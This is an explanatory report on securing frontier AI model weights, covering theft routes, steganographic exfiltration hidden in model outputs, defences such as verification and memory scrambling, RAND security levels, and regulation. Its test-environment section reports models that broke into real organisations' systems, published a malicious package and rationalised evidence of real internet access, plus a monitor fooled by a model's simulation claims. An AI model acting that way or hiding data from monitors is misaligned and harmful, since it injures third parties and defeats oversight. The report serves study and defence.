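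| 0.1 (suggested for Llama 3 70B) | 12.5 GB | 10 seconds | 3 hours |

A developer could respond by lowering the cap to about 7 gigabytes a day, so that the 144-gigabyte file would again take 20 days. That allows enough text for around 240,000 users, which is still practical if the developer has many small groups of servers. The thief also has to do the compression on the developer's own machines, where somebody might notice the extra work.

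### Making stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tried three experimental ways of changing the weights to make them harder to steal or easier to trace if stolen.

One defense was to train a model so that its weights would look more random and compress less well, but this made compression only 3–10% harder.

Another defence was to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can get around this by converting every piece to a standard form. The researchers did this with one layer and got it working inside another model after a few dozen steps of training. Rebuilding a complete model this way was much harder, so the defence may still make theft somewhat harder.

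The researchers preferred a watermark that records which server held a copy of the weights and when. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second. If the stolen model turned up later, the developer could learn where the theft had happened. Meta could not have learned this from the leaked LLaMA weights if every recipient had the same files. But the developer would need the stolen weights to read the watermark. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, a mild test given that the researchers' own repair used a billion. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

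### Checking answers for hidden data

If a developer inspects everything that leaves its servers, a thief can't simply send a weight file to a customer's account. The thief has to hide the file inside normal-looking answers, a practice called steganography.

This is possible because a model often has several good choices for the next word. If "big" and "large" both fit, an intruder who controls the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the answer will still read normally. Someone who knows the code can recover the data from enough answers.

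Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take with this formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days, M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance p of catching the thief each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

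The researchers consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and a thief with up to 200,000 accounts, and they assume a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. The next table uses their upper-limit figures, with compression to 1/32 of the original size.

| What each account receives | Uncompressed weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
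| Text, images and speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, speech and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If a thief using text alone had a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, they would have a 0.25% chance of getting all the weights uncompressed, but an 83% chance if the weights were compressed.

Those odds depend on some assumptions that favour the thief. At roughly this level of compression, Qwen2-1.5B lost about 8 points on MMLU rather than 1.6. The thief would also need to run 200,000 accounts every day, while the largest reseller network in Anthropic's February accusation had just over 20,000. With 20,000 accounts, stealing the compressed weights through text would take about five years and have a 15% chance of success. The formula also keeps the daily risk of detection the same however many accounts the thief uses, though more activity should be easier to notice.

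A developer can make it harder for an intruder to hide data in a model's answers by checking them on a second machine that the intruder doesn't control. Models use random numbers to choose among likely words, and the developer can record the seed, the starting value that generates those numbers. The second machine uses the same prompt, weights and seed to check whether they produce the same words. If the intruder made the server write "large" instead of "big" to encode data, the answers won't match.

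Chips round numbers slightly differently, so even answers no one has tampered with will sometimes fail to match. The check has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can hide a little data among them. Checking also uses computing power, but a machine can check an answer faster than it can write one, and the developer could check only a random sample.

Brown and colleagues point to work on this kind of checking by Rinberg and colleagues (2025), who assume that the developer also limits uploads. The two defences work well together. If checking reduced the share of text that could carry hidden data from 10% to 0.1%, the compressed theft with 200,000 accounts would take 51 years instead of 188 days. No developer appears to have announced that it checks its models' answers this way, so the method is best regarded as a proposal.

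### Scrambling weights in a chip's memory

Upload limits on the developer's servers won't help if a thief takes the data by another route. In a rented data centre, for example, an attacker may be able to read a chip's memory from another customer's machine, from a neighbouring chip or through a device attached to the hardware.

Software normally loads a model's layers in order and puts them in large, unbroken blocks of memory, so somebody who copies the raw contents can work out how they fit together. *CloakLM*, published in June 2026, makes this harder by loading the layers in a random order and scattering their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. The model's software keeps a map of the pieces, so it can use them as before. *CloakLM* also slows down anyone copying data between the chip and the rest of the server by filling idle capacity on that connection with meaningless traffic.

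In the researchers' tests, an attacker rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With the weights scrambled, the attacker couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. That much data makes 32 pieces, so an attacker who has to try different orders faces about 2.6 × 10³⁵ of them. But each piece still contains readable weights, so a cleverer attacker might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together.

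The scrambling had no measurable effect on how quickly the models answered. Loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion, mostly because of the meaningless traffic. If the delay kept growing at that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, though a developer wouldn't have to load it often.

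*CloakLM* is a research prototype that its creators tested on three fairly small models. It also works only if nobody has broken into the server running the model, because an intruder there could read the map. It therefore offers no protection against the thief Brown and colleagues describe, who has already taken over that server.

### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted

Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect data from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia sells AI chips that support it. These chips encrypt the weights that travel between them and the server's main processor, and prevent the cloud company's software from reading the chips' memory.

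This protection is available now, but *CloakLM* reports that most companies run their models without it, partly because it adds around 10–20% to response times. It also leaves the weights unencrypted inside the chip's memory, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down far too much. The chip controls which software can read the weights, but an attacker who can physically probe the memory may get around this. The encryption also covers only a group of connected chips, at most one rack of Nvidia's newest system. If a model is spread over several racks, the developer has to protect the traffic between them in some other way.

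A stricter design, still only a proposal, would put the weights in a sealed device that takes in prompts and sends out answers but never releases the weights unencrypted. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked such a tamper-proof device eighth among their most important security priorities, and confidential computing fourth. It would be hard to build for the largest models, because their weights don't fit on one chip. The seal would have to enclose several chips and the connections between them, and engineers would still need a way to repair or replace the hardware inside.

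### Test environments left open to the internet

Developers also use network limits to contain their own models. Before releasing a model, they test how well it can break into computer systems, often using a version without the safeguards that customers' versions have. If the test machines have no internet access, the model can attack only the targets in the exercise. In 2026, some of these machines had internet access even though the developer believed they didn't.

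Nobody has reported that weights or code leaked in these incidents. Anthropic's tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. But the incidents are good evidence about network limits in general, because a company that is wrong about one connection may be wrong about others.

Several of them involved the supplier Irregular, which tests models for leading developers and whose staff helped write the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. In its exercises, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of text.

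*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company. In a handful of runs, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available.

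Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents mainly to one exercise, in which the invented company had the same name as a real website. Irregular had checked the name but missed the site. The shared name can't be the whole explanation, because it was involved in only one of the three exercises Anthropic counted in its first report, while all three had an open connection.

### Who noticed, and when

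On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had reached the internet and a third party's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company has since tightened limits on access to the internet and model weights.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

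The search had missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the supplier in that case too. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

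Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August involving its model Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quoted a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Irregular says the underlying problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed in July. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. Neither Meta nor Irregular appears to have said who first noticed the incident.

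The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to detect such behaviour. Part of the reason, according to Irregular, is that models in these tests are supposed to attack things, so software that looks for attacks raises alarms constantly. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

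That explains why people missed the incidents in the transcripts, but it is a weaker excuse for missing them in the network traffic. A machine that is supposed to be offline should make no internet connections, so the first successful one should have raised an alarm. Somebody could also have tried to open an ordinary web page from the machine before the test started. Irregular uses internet access in some tests, which would complicate such alarms, but it could have kept a list of the tests meant to have it.

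Another advantage of network alarms is that they don't depend on what the model writes. When Anthropic later tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, the software missed the incident with the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the software treated this as true.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had overlooked evaluations during its security drive in the spring, especially those run by suppliers. Blocking outbound traffic from Anthropic's clusters could not close a connection on Irregular's machines.

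After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It introduced software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. While reviewing its recent evaluations, it found other configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

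Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow similar rules when they test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- The test environment should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model's API.
- The tester should verify this before every evaluation and have the model itself look for ways out, under close supervision.
- The tester should make sure that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one.
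- The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that there is no internet.
- Software should monitor the test as it runs and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted limits.

The rule about instructions may help if another connection is left open by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude that it couldn't reach real websites, which gave Claude a reason to think that the ones it reached were part of the exercise. But better instructions would not be enough. Anthropic later concluded in a review that its models had also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

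Some tests deliberately give a model internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in a test it reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Checking for accidental connections would not have prevented those actions.

In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reported that it did so after its models had, among other things, targeted government websites. The company also planned to improve its monitoring and report on its models' behaviour more often.

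The suspension makes the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a developer that tests without it may underestimate what a model can do after release. Developers could partly solve this by giving models offline copies of websites and software registries. The copies would be expensive to keep up to date, and a model might detect that they were incomplete, but a mistake in a test would be much less likely to harm a real organisation.

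## How secure the leading developers are

A limit on network traffic does nothing about a bribed employee or a stolen disk, so judging a developer's overall security requires considering every route to the weights and deciding which attackers the company should be able to stop. RAND's 2024 study of weight security proposed five levels for doing this, which have become a common yardstick. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level.

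### The attacks RAND catalogued

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted the 38 attacks it identified into nine categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | exploiting software that lacks the latest updates; zero-days |
| Abusing credentials | tricking staff; cracking passwords |
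| Defeating the access controls themselves | flaws or deliberate backdoors in login software |
| Going around the main defences | finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | distillation; tampering with machine-learning software |
| Reaching difficult data or networks | wiretaps; reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | planting a device; an armed break-in |
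| Supply chain | compromising equipment, code or suppliers |
| Human intelligence | bribery; extortion; getting a spy hired |

RAND listed an attack if somebody had already carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was emerging and likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had stayed secret. Attackers have used the vast majority of the listed attacks. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

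The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score reflects the chance that one operation against an average technology company would at least bring the attacker closer to the weights. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them.

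RAND warns against judging an attack by its market price, because a state that already has a tool can use it again for very little. An analyst who estimates that a way to take over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 might wrongly assume that few attackers would use it on a single target. States also work on a scale that companies may not expect. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

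Money spent on one category of security does little for the others. Excellent software security won't stop a bribed engineer, and a thief who finds one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can bypass the rest of the defences.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. RAND describes each class by the people, time and money it has for a single operation. The stronger classes also have tools and infrastructure from earlier work.

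| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
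| SL5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice: a second proof of identity at login, fairly prompt software updates, and a record of who opened what. RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy, requires physical security keys for sensitive access, and pays outsiders to find flaws. SL2 is based on the assumption that nobody inside the company is malicious, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

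At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day. It stores the weights centrally on dedicated machines. Employees can work with them only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive access. The company also sets traps for intruders and hires an elite outside team to attack it with access to its code. RAND wants the company to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

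A company at SL4 builds its most important protections into hardware rather than relying on software alone. These include a limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The company also uses confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs, vets its investors, and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody may enter the storage area unsupervised. The company develops its software and hardware itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it protects the weights as a government would protect top-secret intelligence.

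RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of getting past each layer, they would have about an 11% chance of getting past two layers, 1.2% for four and 0.015% for eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off three layers, an attacker who steals that account no longer has to get past those three separately.

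The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

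These levels cover only the weights. A company close to SL3 could still lose its source code, as OpenAI might have done through its help forum. In their 2026 sequel, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore created a separate set of five levels for algorithmic secrets, with 44 attacks to defend against.

### How far away SL5 is

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". It believed that commercial products and normal industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It left out measures that would need new scientific research, but engineers would still have to develop several of those it included.

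RAND expected some of this work to take years and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Companies cannot easily buy a substitute for that help, because intelligence agencies have seen the attacks their rivals use.

IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and support shared between them. The programme would let the government and the companies protect a model against the strongest states, without requiring them to protect every model that way.

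OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting people with experience relevant to countering state espionage, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These hires help meet RAND's benchmark for SL4, which includes a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies, but SL4 also requires changes to data centres.

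### What the companies promise

The leading developers publish frameworks describing the protections they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Their promises about theft are hard to compare because only some developers say which attackers they intend to stop.

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security controls for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cyberattack. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified adequate controls. It does not tie these controls to RAND's levels.
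- Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to its most dangerous category of model to a small number of experts. It promises protection against theft as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable.
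- xAI, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state.

xAI's statement is the easiest to test, because it describes the attacker and claims that the protection already exists. Meta's is the weakest, since almost any shortfall could count as commercially impracticable. Google's is more precise, but it presents its levels as the minimum that the whole industry should apply, which leaves room for it to argue that acting alone would achieve little. OpenAI likewise reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

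None of the four developers promises in these documents to withstand an attack by a determined state today. Neither does Anthropic, although it has published the most detail about its security target and how that target has changed.

### How Anthropic's target changed

Anthropic has its own scale of sets of protections for models, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

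Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying model development to the protections it had in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

The company had already narrowed the commitment in October 2024, when it dropped a promise to protect models under ASL-2, the lower standard, against distillation. It said copying those models would not lead to a catastrophe because their abilities hadn't reached potentially harmful levels. That may have been true, but the explanation didn't address the commercial harm from copying. US agencies later said the Chinese distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024.

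That month Anthropic also published its plans for ASL-3 security. They shared much with RAND's SL3, including temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and sweeps of the company's premises for listening devices. Anthropic also intended to plant fake model weights as bait, because an honest employee would have no reason to touch them. It called these descriptions non-binding, though it said many of the measures were already in place.

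In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. The change took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that ASL-3 addressed the danger that large numbers of people would get help with chemical or biological weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any user past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Because only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, Anthropic thought they did not significantly affect the risk.

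This argument works if the thief keeps the model, but it is weaker if the thief publishes it, because one employee could then give the weights to everyone, as one recipient of LLaMA did. A standard meant to prevent a catastrophe should account for such an employee even if, as Anthropic could reply, few would want to do that.

The timing also looks bad, even if the company had good reasons. Writing in 2026 about Anthropic's other thresholds, thezvi argued that a company should need much stronger grounds to loosen a rule when an event is about to trigger it. Otherwise the company will be tempted to find reasons the rule doesn't apply.

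### Oliver Habryka's criticism

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued while version 2.2 was in force that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower standard. ASL-3 was still supposed to stop corporate espionage, but Claude runs in data centres belonging to large technology companies, some of which compete with Anthropic. Some of those companies' executives and staff might be able to access the machines that hold Claude's weights.

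Anthropic could exclude these people by treating them as sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that nobody reading the policy would expect this, since the people in question work for other companies and may have interests opposed to Anthropic's. He estimated that hundreds of people might have both the opportunity and a motive, but said the number could be in the tens.

An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as he knew, the company was highly protected against the attackers it had promised to stop. He believed these included people at partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker outside the standard as a security incident. He said the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

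The reply answers part of the criticism, because the exclusion is much smaller than Habryka feared if Anthropic must stop a partner's technician who has no permission to read the weights. The two still disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its commitment, and neither could settle it publicly without showing who at each cloud company had authorised access and what would stop people without it.

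### The rewrite of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. After four smaller revisions, version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The table lists the parts about security.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
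| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research; logging and analysis of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

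Anthropic's plan for the more dangerous models is therefore less demanding than its advice. The company says it can't commit to following the advice if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had expected from the start to need help with some later protections, such as strong protection against misuse by state-level attackers. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models needed those protections. RAND's view of SL5 supports Anthropic on this point, but it offers less support for Anthropic's failure to commit to SL4. SL4 would be expensive and would slow the company down, but RAND did not describe it as impossible.

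The argument about competitors is also weaker for theft than for other risks, because a company that improves its security protects its own valuable weights whatever its rivals do. The public benefits less, however, if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere.

Anthropic has retained some conditional promises. If it develops a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that the risks are contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will match those protections. These promises help only if Anthropic can tell how well its competitors protect themselves, and competitors have good reason to keep that private.

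By April 2026 Anthropic had launched what it calls moonshot projects, which, according to its policy, aim for unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Another goal is to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and the models. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

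### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The reviews also warned of catastrophic misuse if someone stole the most advanced models.

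Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two developers protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered far below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the developers' spending on security did not match the dangers of AI they describe. She thought they could do much more and that governments should require it.

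Both women have relevant experience, but Neuberger is not entirely independent of the standard used, since RAND thanked her as one of the experts who contributed to its 2024 report. Reuters could not verify the story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and reports in other outlets repeated it without adding evidence.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND did them without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because many of the SL3 measures are invisible from outside, such as whether two people must approve access to the weights or whether an alarm sounds when somebody copies them. A reviewer without access has to rely on public documents and what people are willing to say.

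RAND's lack of access could have made its rating too low or too high, since it could have missed defences that Anthropic keeps secret or faults that only an insider would find. Before July 2026, for example, a reviewer reading Anthropic's description of its test environments would not have learned that some of them had internet access.

Anthropic's policy gives some support to the "just below SL3" rating. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against each takes a similar investment, and a company at SL3 has to be able to stop both. ASL-3 doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet it in full and still fall short of SL3, at least against its most capable employees.

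The reports give no comparable detail about OpenAI and no ratings for Google, Meta or xAI, whose security could be better or worse.

### What Anthropic admitted in August

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August 2026 risk report. Faisal writes that the company described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put sophisticated insiders "out of scope", along with state attackers who use a new series of zero-days. It also said that no leading developer, including itself, was secure enough against such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to reach that level of security.

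Anthropic does not exclude attackers merely because they work for a government. State hackers often use known flaws or stolen passwords because these methods require few resources and reveal little. But the attackers Anthropic does exclude are the most likely to succeed against a well-defended company.

Anthropic's claim about other developers is harder to accept on its word, because it can't inspect their systems and its own weakness looks less serious if they share it. The claim is still plausible, since no developer has publicly shown that it has reached SL4.

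*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also disclosed that monitoring after the fact still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. RAND asks companies to log every sensitive interaction with the weights from SL2 upwards. The gap may mostly concern how employees use models, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic falls short of SL2, but it would make a dishonest insider harder to catch. In an April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had acknowledged errors in its processes, including those for security, and said that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

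The August report covered models up to 15 July. thezvi notes that one of them was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intended to use it only internally. A model that isn't offered to customers is easier to protect because fewer servers have to hold its weights. But this model is also a more valuable target, and a competitor can't distill it by opening an account.

Leading AI companies now have discoveries worth stealing, as well as model weights. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by these companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. A spy who learned of such a discovery might be able to use it without the model that made it.

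Outsiders had not formally checked the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, may request an external review but had not done so. The policy otherwise requires one only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information important to judging the risk. Reviewers must have expertise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but they don't need experience in breaking into data centres, which would be more useful for reviewing the chapter on security.

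### What European law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

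A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must state which attackers its security is meant to stop and adopt measures to stop them. The list must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The company must report any theft of its weights within five days of learning of it. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since stealing the weaker model would add little danger.

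Companies can draft their own frameworks or start from a template. METR (2025) published a sample based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blank sections, but cautioned that the sample might not fully comply. A well-written framework is useful, but an inspector still has to check whether the company follows it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that its protection is adequate.

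The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, which is large enough to influence a security budget if the Commission can show what an adequate budget would have bought. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders might be an early test, because the Code requires companies to consider insiders, but which ones is open to argument.

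### California's law and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure and sets no minimum level of security. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

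A company could therefore comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. But a company that publishes an ambitious plan and ignores it may now be breaking the law, when before it would only have faced embarrassment.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The penalties go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law requires no independent audit, so the attorney general may depend on employees to reveal a violation. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

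Under the reporting rule, developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so the rule would not require a developer to report a spy who copied a model and kept it quiet. If the developer had signed the European Code, it would have to report the same theft to the AI Office within five days.

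The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, may lead to outside inspections. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

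Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so auditors who start on time will have to begin without them. It is not yet clear how closely the auditors will examine the protection of weights. If they get access to the systems that RAND could not see, they could check whether Anthropic and OpenAI have the measures SL3 requires. The companies would then have to decide how much of the findings to publish.

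## The dispute over how much to guard

A developer can learn from an audit which of RAND's levels it has reached, but people disagree about which level it should aim for. Some want model weights guarded like military secrets. Others want developers to publish their weights, and a third group would guard only the models that could do serious harm.

### The case for guarding far more

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about espionage, made the best-known case for tight security in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within three or four years. He also argued that if China stole a system that could do AI research by itself, the United States would lose its lead and both countries would race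 ahead with no time to make the technology safe.

Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China. He was more worried about algorithmic secrets, because developers were already working out the methods they would use for AGI. He thought those methods could help China as much as ten times more computing power. He also thought companies could protect them, since perhaps a few dozen people at each one need the key details of any given breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

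The weights would need much more protection. He wanted data centres, including those that serve customers, guarded like military bases and cut off from outside networks. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material and accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. He believed only a government could provide this. A security expert had told him that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority.

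Others have since tried to work out the practical details. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on more than 100 interviews, some with former state hackers, to examine how a secure national project could succeed or fail. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, has a more modest aim. One of its leaders said in a talk published by FAR.AI that it wanted to give American developers the option of reaching SL5 within three years. A company could then lock down the models that needed it without imposing the security of a weapons laboratory on all its work.

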